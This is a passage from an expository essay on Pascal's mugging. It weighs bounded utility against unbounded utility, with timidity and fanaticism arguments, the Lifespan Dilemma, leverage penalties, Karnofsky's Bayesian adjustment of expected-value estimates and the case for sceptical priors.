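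An agent with a sceptical prior might take this way out, arguing that its expectations are finite and will stay finite, so it will never face the troublesome gambles. But in Savage's theory, an agent has to rank the two tickets even if no one could sell them.

One can also doubt that Savage's axioms are the right standard of rationality. The forum post *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* argues that they usually let an act have the same expected utility as another that dominates it (is never worse and sometimes better). This can happen when the possible states form an infinite list, because the axioms then give each state a probability of zero. An act that yields 1/n units in the nth state is better in every state than one that yields nothing, yet both have an expected utility of zero. The boundedness theorem shows that anyone who rejects a ceiling on utility must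 reject at least one of Savage's axioms, but this doesn't settle the matter for someone who has other reasons to revise the theory.

### Is value proportional to the number of lives?

Much of the resistance to a ceiling comes from the assumption that a life adds the same amount of value whatever else exists. On this assumption, if one inhabited planet is worth 1 unit, n copies of it are worth n units. Defenders of a ceiling point out that this claim about value doesn't follow from expected utility theory.

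One argument that value is proportional to number starts from small cases. It seems right to pay ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000. The usual explanation is that both numbers are tiny compared with all the birds there are, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. But this only shows that value is roughly proportional to number for small changes, which is also true if utility approaches a bound smoothly. It doesn't show that the same holds for a change as large as the one the mugger offers.

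For large changes, proportionality recommends gambles that most people would surely think reckless. Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives, or take a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If value is proportional to the number of people, the gamble is worth 10^101 lives, ten times as much as the certain option. A sceptical prior doesn't avoid this problem, because a 10% chance isn't tiny and the example doesn't depend on believing a stranger's story.

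Other cases suggest that the value of an experience can depend on what else exists. Suppose you could either live a normal life for another n years, or live one more year and then relive it n times, with your memory wiped after each repetition. If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, you should choose to repeat a year that is better than average, but few people would. Or suppose Alice and Bob are both in danger and you can save only one. You then learn that someone has just made a copy of Alice, and that the copy is on her way to a distant planet to live out her life. That seems to be a reason to save Bob, even though the copy will never meet any of you again.

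These examples count against strict proportionality, but they don't establish that utility has a ceiling. Someone could hold that repeated years and copied people add little value while the value of different lives grows without limit. The choice between civilisations doesn't establish a ceiling either. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of people, and extinction has a utility of zero, the certain option is worth 100 units and the gamble 10.2, so the agent turns the gamble down even though its utility has no ceiling.

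To test whether utility has a ceiling, we have to hold the probability fixed and let the reward grow. Suppose everyone has a 99.999% chance of living happily for a trillion years, and you can exchange it for a 10^-100 chance that everyone lives happily for N years. Many people think accepting would be foolish, however large N is. Growing doubt about the offer can't explain their refusal, because the probability stays the same as N grows. If they maximise expected utility and would refuse for every N, there must be a limit to how much a longer happy life for everyone is worth to them.

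## The cost of a ceiling: indifference to scale

An agent with a ceiling on its utility refuses to give the mugger five dollars because, past some point, it hardly cares about the number of people his promise involves. Critics call this scope insensitivity. Survey researchers have found it in people even when the numbers are ordinary, where it looks like a plain mistake.

### 2,000 birds or 200,000

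After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon faced claims for damage to wildlife that most people would never see. Economists estimate the value of such wildlife by asking people in surveys what they would pay to protect it. In a study funded by Exxon, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether the answers make sense.

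Their questionnaire asked what people would pay for regulations requiring covers over ponds of waste oil, in which migrating waterfowl die. Its three versions differed only in whether the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. At two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta, 1,205 people filled in one version each. The amounts they offered did not rise with the number of birds, whether the researchers compared averages or whole distributions. In a second experiment, with 1,607 people, respondents would pay no more to reduce the effects of all oil spills than to reduce those of small spills alone. When people named their own figure, the estimate was higher for small spills alone.

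Exxon had an interest in discrediting such surveys, though the researchers say the company did not influence their work. They also say they can't tell from the experiments why the answers stayed about the same as the number of birds grew. Part of the reason may be that each respondent saw only one number. Someone who reads only "20,000 birds" has little to compare it with. A later study, which Desvousges and colleagues cite in their second edition, found that respondents were more sensitive to scale when they could choose between different levels.

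An agent that valued birds by U(n) = 1 − e^(−n/10^10), the smooth ceiling from the previous section, would not make this mistake. It would value saving 200,000 birds 99.999 times as much as saving 2,000. The formula would reproduce the flat answers only if the 10^10 were replaced by a few hundred. At 500, for example, saving 2,000 birds has 98% of the value of saving 200,000.

When far more lives are at stake, the same agent does behave like the people in Atlanta. Saving 100 billion lives has a utility of 0.99995, so saving 100 times as many adds only 0.005%. Seeing the two numbers side by side would not change the agent's mind, because it understands both and still cares very little about the difference. The bird study therefore can't show that a ceiling is a mistake, and one has to look instead at the choices a ceiling leads to.

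### Turning down any reward

Suppose the agent is sure of saving 50 billion lives, which has a utility of 0.993. Someone offers to exchange this for a 99% chance of saving a larger number and a 1% chance of saving nobody. No number of lives has a utility above 1, so the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.990. The agent refuses, whether the larger number is 100 billion or a googolplex.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call this timidity in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A theory is timid if, for any drop in probability, however small, there is some case in which no increase in the reward can make up for it. The smooth ceiling fits this definition. An agent sure of saving 70 billion lives won't accept a 0.1% risk of losing them for any reward, and one sure of saving 139 billion won't accept a risk of one in a million. In general, an agent sure of saving n lives turns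 down any risk of losing them that is greater than e^(−n/10^10). For a trillion lives, that is about 4 × 10^-44. The ceiling that stops the agent from chasing tiny chances of gain therefore also makes it turn down gains of any size to avoid a tiny chance of loss.

### The deathbed tickets

Avoiding timidity is difficult. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, you are on your deathbed when God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket has less than a one in 10^21 chance of giving you 10^50,000 years, and you die that night.

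Each swap multiplied the expected years of life by almost ten, so refusing any one of them looks foolish. But accepting them all means trading a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. The general proof follows.

1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then there is some slight drop in probability, say 0.1%, that a large enough increase in the reward always outweighs.
2. Start with any good x, for certain. By step 1, there is a reward y₁ such that getting y₁ with probability 0.999 is better than getting x for certain. There is also a y₂ such that getting y₂ with probability 0.999² is better still, and so on.
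3. A finite number of these swaps brings the probability below any positive number. Getting down to 10^-100 takes about 230,000.
4. Suppose "better than" is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Then the last ticket is better than x for certain.

Since x can be arbitrarily good and the final probability arbitrarily small, the theory is fanatical, or what Beckstead and Thomas call "reckless". Every theory is therefore timid, fanatical or non-transitive.

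The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory, so it also applies to other decision rules. An expected utility maximiser must have transitive preferences, because it ranks acts by a single number. It is fanatical if its utility function has no ceiling and timid if it has one.

An agent that applies the smooth ceiling to years of life accepts eleven swaps and refuses the twelfth. By then it has a 98.9% chance of 100 billion years, and the devil is offering a 98.8% chance of a trillion. This refusal alone doesn't make the agent timid, because an agent with no ceiling can also stop. If its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its years, it stops after about 1,000 swaps. But the devil could tempt that agent to continue by multiplying the years by more than ten, whereas the agent with the ceiling would refuse however many years he offered.

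Refusing to swap tickets is easier to defend when the years at stake are one's own. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Francis changes the tickets so that each saves ten times as many lives as the one before. Someone who refuses a swap then lets a vast number of other people die to avoid a slightly greater risk of saving nobody.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky had described a similar chain of trades in *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009). You begin with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, a powerful being called Omega will raise your possible lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years and multiply your chance of getting it by 0.999999, reducing it to 79.99992%. Omega then keeps offering such trades for free. After some 2.3 billion trades, your chance of surviving the hour is one in 10^1000. You gladly pay another penny to return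 to your original 80% chance, having spent two pennies in total and gained nothing.

These rewards grow fast enough to tempt even the logarithmic agent, for whom the first trade raises the utility of surviving from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). The post credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who had offered it as a refutation of unbounded utility. Dai pointed out that if utility has no ceiling, a one in 3^^^3 chance of a long enough life is better than an 80% chance of a shorter one. Yudkowsky added the small steps, which make the conclusion harder to reject because anyone who rejects it has to say which trade they would refuse. He admitted that the dilemma confused him.

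One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky saw how foolish scope insensitivity is and jumped to the opposite extreme, where no life may ever count for less than another. A ceiling in the billions or above might be a sensible middle ground, but an agent that adopts it still has to refuse some trade, however good the terms.

A sceptical prior doesn't help an agent escape either chain. When a mugger makes a promise, the agent has to estimate how likely he is to keep it, and a sceptical agent can choose a very low number. But the probabilities on the devil's tickets are given. The proof compares the tickets on the assumption that they work as described, so doubts about whether they would are irrelevant. An agent with unbounded utility has to prefer some ticket that looks nearly worthless to a sure good, even if its prior implies that nobody will ever offer it such a ticket.

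### Small losses that no gain can outweigh

Beckstead and Thomas answer one possible defence of timidity, that even a slight risk to an enormous good is a serious matter. They describe a raffle in which the good is already unlikely. There is a 10% chance that someone draws the golden ticket, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify the machine so that it usually saves 10,000, but one time in 100 it malfunctions and saves only 999. A second modification raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in a malfunction to 998. Each modification multiplies the usual number by ten and reduces the number saved in a malfunction by one, so each seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves 10^1003 lives when it works and nobody when it malfunctions.

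An agent with the smooth ceiling allows nine modifications but forbids the tenth. In 99 of every 100 draws of the golden ticket, the tenth would increase the number saved from one trillion to ten trillion. In the other draw it would reduce the number from 991 to 990, and the agent gives that one life more weight than the additional nine trillion.

Another of their examples uses a fair coin. In the first gamble, heads gives you 10^10 years of happy life and tails gives you an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives you 10^80 years and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years already brings your utility extremely close to the ceiling, you should choose the first gamble to avoid the extra second.

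Defenders of a ceiling can reply that people are cautious too. Most would not risk a future civilisation of 10^100 people for a 10% chance of one a hundred times larger. But losing that gamble means extinction, whereas in the coin toss the agent gives up nearly 10^80 years to avoid half a second of expected misery. Raising the ceiling avoids the problem for these numbers, but there is always a similar example nearer the new ceiling.

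### Lives one cannot affect

How close the world is to a ceiling depends on everything good in it, including what happened long ago or in other galaxies. If the total already includes a trillion good lives, the smooth ceiling reduces the value of saving anyone else by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. Beckstead and Thomas object that it is implausible to call lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty trivial just because things once went well in a remote galaxy.

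With this curve, a known number of distant lives does not affect choices between gambles with lives, because it scales down the value each gamble adds by the same factor. It matters only when the agent weighs lives against something it values separately, such as keeping a promise. If the number of distant lives is uncertain, it can also reverse choices between gambles. The table below adapts an example from Beckstead and Thomas to the smooth ceiling.

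| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 5 × 10^-13 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant lives, whatever the agent does | 300 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Lives the long shot creates | 0 | 300 billion | 0 |
| Lives the even chance creates | 3 × 10^23 | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers the long shot even though the even chance is a trillion times more likely to succeed and would create a trillion times as many lives. This is because the even chance succeeds only if the distant lives exist, and those lives would already have brought the world's utility almost to the ceiling. Without the distant lives, the agent would choose the even chance. As Francis puts it in a version about saving lives, what one should do depends on whether somebody in a distant galaxy tried to help the people there.

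The same sensitivity lets tiny probabilities decide choices again. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the people of a utopia have good records of a happy past, but can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified them to hide its horrors. Suppose a trillion good lives have been lived if the records are true, and hardly any if they are false. The utopians must choose between an act that saves ten billion people if the records are true and an act that saves one person if they are false. With the smooth ceiling, the second act is better whenever the probability that the records are false is above about 2 × 10^-34.

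A defender can reply that the value of a life plausibly does depend on what else exists. In the earlier example, learning that a copy of Alice was safe on another planet seemed to be a reason to save Bob. But that is because the copy is so similar to Alice, whereas under a ceiling any good life anywhere lowers the value of an additional one. A defender can also point out that the utopians' choices aren't decided by whoever names the largest number, since no story about the past can make a life count for more than it would at the start of the curve.

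A more radical reply is to apply the ceiling only to the difference the agent makes, ignoring everything it can't affect. The agent in the table would then choose the even chance. But many agents who reason this way can do badly together. Suppose a thousand of them each choose between saving 50 billion people for certain and an independent 99% chance of saving 10^20. Each takes the certain option, and together they save 50 trillion. If they all gambled instead, the chance of saving fewer than 50 trillion would be 10^-2000.

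### Worse for everyone

A ceiling on the value of outcomes can also conflict with people's interests. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that if the goodness of an outcome is the sum of people's well-being, an agent with bounded utility will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall. The principle is called "ex ante" because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

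In a talk on the subject, Kosonen traces the conflict to the step from total well-being to utility. Total well-being has no upper limit, so a bounded utility can't be proportional to it. Suppose one policy gives each of 100 billion people a good life for certain. Another gives a 99% chance that each of them has a life ten times as good, and a 1% chance that none of them has a life. If a good life counts as 1, each person's expected well-being is 1 under the first policy and 9.9 under the second, so everyone has reason to want the second. But if the smooth ceiling applies to the total, the first policy has a utility of 0.99995 and the second at most 0.99, so the agent imposes the first on everybody.

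Making individuals cautious about their own lives doesn't remove the conflict, because a gamble that is modest for each person can be enormous in total. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences and its members' preferences all follow expected utility theory, and the group's preferences satisfy the Pareto principle, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Even if each member's utility has a ceiling, when everyone has equal weight the ceiling on the sum rises with every person added, and the sum has no upper limit if the population can grow without limit.

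Defenders can reject the assumption that goodness is a sum, since they already deny that a life adds the same value whatever else exists. They can also reject ex ante Pareto. In the example, everyone wins or loses together, and one may think that a 1% risk of losing everybody is worse than 100 billion separate 1% risks of losing one person. Many people feel this way about human extinction. But here the agent would overrule every person affected, though each would be better off taking the risk, and it would do so even if the possible lives were a million times better.

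### Where to put the ceiling

The argument for a ceiling doesn't determine how high it should be. With 10^10 in the formula, the agent starts losing interest in numbers at a few times the Earth's present population, which seems parochial. With 10^30, it still cares about much larger numbers, but a higher ceiling lets a barely credible mugger take more from it.

Defenders of a ceiling can say that expected utility theory never tells an agent what to value, so the ceiling's height is no more arbitrary than how much an agent values its friends compared with its money. A contribution to the LessWrong discussion *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests that an agent with a large but finite ceiling would behave quite normally. If it can attain an outcome of nearly maximal value, the best way to do so is probably to keep its options open, learn how the world works and stay sane.

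An agent unsure where the ceiling belongs might take a weighted average of the possible utility functions. Beckstead and Thomas show that this is dangerous if one of those functions has no ceiling. Suppose the agent gives almost all the weight to the smooth ceiling, and one in a million to a utility of n/10^10, which grows without limit. For 10^100 lives, the unbounded function contributes 10^84 to the average and the bounded one less than 1. The average is therefore unbounded too, so the agent is fanatical.

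The danger is more general than this example. Suppose the agent's preferences and every moral theory it takes seriously follow expected utility theory, and the agent prefers option A to option B whenever all those theories rank A at least as high as B and some rank it higher. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero, so a single unbounded theory makes the sum unbounded.

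Beckstead and Thomas point out that one may take this as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. Some philosophers say instead that one should act on the moral theory one finds most credible. An agent who did so could keep its ceiling but would have to ignore every other theory, even one it found almost as credible.

### Near the floor

If the smooth curve is mirrored for losses, a certain loss of 50 billion lives has a utility of −0.993. A gamble with a 99% chance of losing more lives than that and a 1% chance of losing none has an expected utility of at least −0.99, however many lives could be lost. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, even if it could lose a googolplex of lives. Near the ceiling, the same agent was too cautious to gamble for any gain, however large.

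The agent will even make a disaster worse in exchange for a trivial benefit. Suppose one person is saved if a coin lands heads, and a trillion people die if it lands tails. The agent would change the terms so that heads saves two people and tails kills 10^100, because saving the second person adds 10^-10 to the utility of heads, while the additional deaths subtract less than 10^-43 from the utility of tails.

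Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to accept than anything that happens near the ceiling. More happy years may in some sense eventually add less to a life, but further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad just because there have already been so many.

A defender can put the floor much further down than the ceiling is up. If harms start to count for less only at around 10^20 lives, the agent gives proper weight to the loss of a trillion lives and to even larger disasters. But it is also easier to mug. The agent will refuse to give up 0.001 lives to avert a sufficiently vast threat only if its credence in the threat is below 10^-23, whereas with the symmetrical curve 10^-13 was enough. It would also still prefer the gamble to the certain loss once the numbers were large enough. Removing the floor would solve this, but then any threat would work if it was big enough.

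### What accepting every swap would cost

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some objections to rejecting fanaticism apply only to implausible ways of rejecting it, and that fanatics face the more general difficulties too. Beckstead and Thomas themselves describe two serious problems with fanaticism that a ceiling on utility avoids.

The first is a conflict between principles that seem almost indisputable. For any reward x₀, a fanatical theory implies that there is a reward x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then a reward x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble could then give x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on without end. This gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ and nothing otherwise, so it is better than x₁ for certain. By the same reasoning,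 it is better than x₂, x₃ and every other prize it could give.

Suppose you have a ticket for this gamble and a friend has one for an identical, independent gamble. Whatever your friend wins, she would rather have your unplayed ticket. It seems to follow that your ticket is better than hers, but the two are equally good. A fanatic has to deny either that inference or the even more obvious principle that an act is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The gamble generalises the St Petersburg game, and the argument works even for fanatics who don't maximise expected utility.

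The second cost concerns infinite rewards. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite reward to any sure good, and an infinite reward is presumably better than the finite one. So the fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, though not certain, that infinite value is unattainable. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to attain infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and they will never stop unless they become certain that it is hopeless.

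## Making vast stakes improbable: leverage penalties and sceptical priors

An agent with unbounded utility can still refuse the mugger if it finds his promises less credible the more they offer. Under the inequality P ≤ c/|U|, a promise of ten times as many lives has to be about ten times less probable. Such a prior is easy to write down but hard to justify by anything other than the wish to avoid paying the mugger. Its defenders have tried to justify it on three separate grounds.

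### Few people can decide the fate of many

Suppose a world contains a million people, one of whom decides whether the others live or die. Someone who knows only that she is one of the million should assign a probability of one in a million to being the decider. This is the idea behind Hanson's leverage penalty. For your act to settle the fate of N other people, someone must be in that position, and that person must be you. The second condition has a prior probability of about 1/N.

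The argument still works if more than one person decides someone's fate. If each person's fate has only one decider, there are at most as many pairs of decider and affected person as there are people. Someone who decides the fate of N people is the decider in N of these pairs, so at most one person in N can have that much power. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an event and up to ten events settling a person's fate. That makes at most 100 pairs per person, so the chance of having such power over N people is at most 100/N, and the factor of 100 hardly matters when N is a googolplex.

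Yudkowsky adds that the same reasoning works for nodes in a network of causes and effects instead of people. The network must be finite, because in an infinite population everyone could control a million others without any two people controlling the same person. Yudkowsky responds that if the problem arises only with infinity, its source may be infinity itself.

### Complexity and leverage together

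Under a prior with both penalties, a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe and puts N lives in your hands has a probability of about 2^-K/N. Now suppose you see evidence that is L times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. As long as the probability remains small, the evidence multiplies it by about L. The expected number of lives saved by paying is then

N × (2^-K/N) × L = 2^-K × L.

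N has cancelled out. Suppose K = 20 and the mugger asks for the usual five dollars, which is equivalent to 0.001 lives. With no evidence, the offer is worth about a millionth of a life, so the agent refuses. The agent pays once L exceeds 0.001 × 2^20, or about 1,000, whether the mugger promises to save a thousand people or 3^^^3.

Naming a bigger number can even weaken the mugger's offer. In the earlier example, raising the offer from a googol lives to a googolplex took 20 more bits. Because the leverage penalty cancels the growth in the reward, those extra bits now make the offer a million times less valuable.

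Twenty bits is also very little for a story about a being from outside our universe. At 332 bits, the agent would not pay until L reached about 10^97.

Yudkowsky imagines someone who accepts the leverage penalty and then sees the mugger open a gap in the sky. She judges this sight at least a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth, so she raises the probability that she can save 3^^^3 people from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3. That is still tiny, but she pays because the offer is now worth a billion lives in expectation. If his story also carries a 20-bit complexity penalty, the offer is worth about 950 lives. In both cases her decision depends on the strength of his evidence and not on how many lives he promises to save. Yudkowsky finds this more sensible than ignoring what she saw, though it bothers him that she pays while claiming to be almost certain that her money will do no good.

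The leverage penalty doesn't stop the mugging without the complexity penalty. If an agent gives a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to an offer to save 3^^^3 people for five dollars, paying saves one life in expectation, which is a very low price for a life. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent offers a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people. It gives this a probability 500 times as high, so it expects to save one life for a penny. Worse, there is a similar hypothesis for every larger number of people, and each adds one expected life, so the total is infinite.

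### Why the total stays finite

Yudkowsky says that with both penalties the sum "should converge". One can prove this if one assumes that utility is proportional to the number of people affected and that the descriptions of hypotheses are prefix-free, meaning that no complete description is the beginning of a longer one. For example, the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111 are prefix-free.

If we toss a fair coin forever, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the chance that the record begins with a particular K-bit description is 2^-K. The record can't begin with two different descriptions, because no description is the beginning of another. So these chances add up to at most 1. For the four descriptions above, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

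Each hypothesis contributes N × 2^-K/N = 2^-K lives to the expected stakes, so the total across all hypotheses is at most one life before the agent sees any evidence. By the limit on updating derived earlier, evidence to which the agent gave probability P(E) can raise that total to at most 1/P(E) lives.

Probabilities are supposed to describe the world, so Yudkowsky asks what kind of reality this prior would fit. He proposes a collection of all computable worlds. Each world with a K-bit program has a share of existence proportional to 2^-K, split among all the nodes in its causal network. He calls this share "magical reality fluid", a name he chose to sound wrong because he is confused about the subject. The picture suggests that the two penalties are consistent with each other, but it gives little independent reason to believe in either.

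### Earthlings and voters

Yudkowsky shows that a leverage penalty still allows people to believe that they matter a lot, at least for stakes on the scale of the visible universe. He supposes that the galaxies within our reach could one day support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that this depends on the roughly 10^11 people who have lived on Earth so far. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes deliver about a million bits a second. A look around the room therefore provides enough evidence, provided that only people on early Earth have experiences like ours.

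Under the leverage penalty, you can consistently believe that you hold the fate of N others only if you also believe that your experiences are rare enough to pick out someone in that position. This is possible when N is 10^80, but Yudkowsky thinks it is impossible when N is a googolplex, because far more people would be hallucinating the scene in the alley than living through it.

The leverage penalty doesn't undermine the case for voting. Suppose an election affects all ten million of its voters and is close enough for each vote to have a one in ten million chance of deciding it. Each voter then decides the outcome for one person in expectation, which is the most the average person can do under the counting argument. The one in ten million chance already includes the leverage penalty, so if the better result is worth $100 to each person, a vote for it is worth $100 in expectation, with no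 further discount.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky came to the mugging through his work rating charities at GiveWell, which looks for those that do the most good per dollar. Some donors relied on rough calculations that made speculative projects look thousands of times better than proven ones. He replied in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

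Karnofsky starts with a website that ranks beers. The site treats every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. A high rating based on little evidence stays close to the average, and he thinks estimates of how much good an action does should work the same way.

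Suppose experience tells you that the value of your actions follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone then estimates the value of a particular action as X, with a standard error of s. Bayes' theorem weights the prior mean and the estimate by the reciprocals of their variances, which are 1 and 1/s²:

adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²).

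The mugger's estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky sets s equal to X. The adjusted value is then X/(1 + X²), which is 0.5 when X is 1, 0.099 when X is 10, 0.001 when X is 1,000, and about 10^-100 when X is a googol.

A larger promise is therefore worth less, whereas under the leverage penalty its size makes no difference. Karnofsky welcomes this result. He would take a threat to harm one person more seriously than a threat to harm 100, and the latter more seriously than a threat to harm 3^^^3. He contrasts his adjustment with the apparently cautious practice of assuming that an estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless. That practice values an offer of X at 0.0001X, so the mugger can cancel the discount by multiplying the promise by 10,000.

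The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in the comments that Karnofsky was objecting to the use of raw estimates in place of correctly calculated expectations. Some readers took Karnofsky to be rejecting expected value itself, but the adjusted figure is an expected value, so an agent that uses it still maximises expected utility, with a more sceptical prior.

### What the error and the prior each contribute

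The result depends heavily on how fast the error grows with the estimate. The table gives the adjusted value for four assumptions about that growth, all under the same normal prior.

| Standard error of the estimate | X = 1 | X = 10 | X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
| Square root of X | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| X/2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

If the error is fixed, the mugger can get any price by raising X, even with a normal prior. If the error grows as the square root of X, the value levels off at 1, and it declines only if the error grows faster.

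Ord suggested the second and third of these in a comment on a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, because he doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate. Karnofsky replied that in back-of-the-envelope work, the chance that the action is actually no better than average stays about the same however high the estimate is. His assumption fixes this chance at 16%, which requires the error to be proportional to X.

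An estimate of X with a standard error of X is very weak evidence. However large X is, the estimate favours a true value of X over a true value of 0 by only 1.65 to 1, less than the 2 to 1 from a single correctly predicted coin toss. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, calculates the 1.65 ratio for an estimate of 1 and argues that evidence this weak could never have outweighed such a confident prior.

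Several independent estimates can support a higher adjusted value than one can. If n estimates all give X, each with an error of X, the combined error is X divided by the square root of n, and the adjusted value peaks at half the square root of n. With a hundred such estimates, the adjusted value rises to 5 when X is 10, then falls as X increases further. For this reason, Karnofsky prefers charities whose case holds up when examined from many angles to those with the highest single estimate.

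The mugger's estimate carries so little information that it barely changes the agent's beliefs, so the shape of the agent's prior matters a great deal. A normal prior makes extreme values very improbable. Its density ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10^-22 of its density at the mean. But Karnofsky's argument doesn't require such thin tails. If the error equals X, the adjusted value approaches the prior mean as X grows, under any prior with a finite mean.

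The difficulty lies in that condition. *on priors*, an essay on the shape of such distributions, favours a log-normal or a Pareto distribution for the value of charitable projects. In a Pareto distribution, the probability of a value above x is proportional to 1/x^a for some fixed a. Karnofsky's argument works if a is 1.5, because the mean is then finite. If a is 1, the mean is infinite before the mugger speaks, and ignoring him doesn't make it finite. Karnofsky's adjustment explains why a stranger's claim should hardly move an agent whose expectations are already finite, but it can justify that starting point only by appeal to experience, and nobody's experience extends to actions that affect 3^^^3 people.

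An example from *Bayesian Adjustment* shows the same thing. An imaginary charity has a 50% chance of producing a return of 1 and one chance in 10,000 of producing 100, and otherwise produces nothing. Suppose an analysis puts the return at 100, and that such analyses are right half the time and pick one of the three answers at random the rest of the time. A return of 100 is now about four times as likely as before, but it still contributes only 0.04 to the expected value, while a return of 1 contributes 0.5. If the high return were a million instead of 100, with the same prior probability, it would contribute 400. A sceptical prior therefore keeps large returns from dominating the expected value only if it gives larger returns correspondingly lower probabilities.

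In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) later tried to do without very thin tails by treating an explicit calculation as one model among several. Suppose your best guess is that a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^50 lives, or 10^44 in expectation, but you are so unsure that the right answer could be almost any size up to 10^49. The model's distribution is then nearly flat over the range that matters, so combining it with what you know about donations in general barely changes your estimate.

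Karnofsky sees this as better than relying on a ceiling on utility. He would gladly pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, for astronomically large N, and would still refuse the mugger. An agent with bounded utility would turn down both offers once N was large enough. Karnofsky says his model separates the two offers without giving the mugger's claim an infinitesimal probability. But his worked example uses medians, because distributions with very fat tails gave unrealistically high means. He believes the qualitative points also hold for means, but he did not construct an example. An expected utility maximiser needs the mean, so this version leaves open the part of the problem that the normal prior had settled by assumption.

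Under Karnofsky's adjustment, the value of voting depends on how good the estimate is, and a small chance of changing the result doesn't in itself count against it. Suppose someone estimates that voting is worth 2 units, two standard deviations better than an average use of the time. If good polling data keep the error to 0.5, the adjusted value is 1.6. If the estimate is a guess with an error of 2, the adjusted value is 0.4.

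### Choosing a prior in order to act

The remaining defence is openly practical. On this view, an agent has to start with some prior, and no evidence can select the first one, so the agent may as well start with one that lets it make decisions. This defence does not rely on counting or experience to show that vast stakes are improbable.

Its defenders compare this with the way we learn. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, the two that remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, are still equally likely. To expect another head, you must have favoured orderly sequences from the start. Similarly, we favour simple hypotheses because otherwise we could learn nothing. We can't justify this preference by pointing out that the world has been orderly until now, because drawing any lesson from the past already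 depends on it.

A sceptical prior has a similar role in choice. To keep both its unbounded values and its decision rule, an agent has to start by assuming that vast stakes are sufficiently improbable. Otherwise, as de Blanc showed, it may have no expected utilities to compare. This is less strange than it sounds on Savage's approach, because an agent's probabilities are already part of how it chooses. An agent that would rather stake a prize on one event than on another counts as thinking the first more probable.

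The comparison supports having some sceptical prior, but not any particular one. Many priors allow learning, including one that favours simple hypotheses but makes an exception for a single complicated one. Many also keep expected utilities finite, yet lead to different choices. A defender may even give infinite stakes a probability of zero, which avoids every problem about infinite value, but then no evidence could ever convince the agent that the stakes are infinite.

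Voting shows how much the choice matters. The prior described in an earlier section, which divides the probability of each hypothesis by 1 plus its stakes, would divide a voter's one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote by another ten million. Her vote would then be worth a thousandth of a cent instead of $100. Studying the polls could not reverse this, because she cannot observe beforehand whether her vote will be decisive.

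A practical defender can avoid this by applying the penalty only to stakes far larger than any election's, since a finite number of hypotheses with moderate stakes can't make the sum diverge. The agent would then accept a long shot when, like a voter, it has good grounds for thinking the chance is small but real, and would reject one supported only by the fact that nobody can rule it out. The agent would also have to choose where the penalty should begin.

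## The charge of wishful thinking

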